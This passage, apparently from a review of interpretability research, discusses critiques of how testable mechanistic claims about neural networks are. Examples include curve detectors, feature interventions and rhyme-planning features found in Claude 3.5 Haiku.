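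Leavitt and Morcos included *Zoom In* among works that made claims based only on visualisation or qualitative properties. This criticism is unfair to the research on curve detectors, which used measured tuning curves and a handmade replacement, but reasonable for the dog-head circuit.

Hu and colleagues raise a related concern about newer work, that researchers tend to assume a model organises a behaviour at whatever level their method gave good results. The Dallas experiments illustrate this, since features and neurons both gave a convincing account. Hu and colleagues recommend testing neighbouring levels and changing several components together. In mice preparing a movement, for example, activity in one region of the cortex recovered after experimenters briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, but not when they silenced it in both. Silencing both sides was necessary to show that each could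 restore the other.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) replies that causal and mechanistic studies come closer to the standard Leavitt and Morcos set, because they more often make claims that an experiment could disprove. It still finds most of these claims only weakly or moderately testable. A stronger claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, a predicted effect and a clear criterion for failure. Replacing Texas with California has a clear predicted effect, but a stable unit is harder to find because two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

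Lindsey and colleagues defend their examples as existence proofs. One well-tested case shows that a model can do something, but not how often it does so. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the next line, and changing them changed the line's last word. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or their transcoder had missed the plan.
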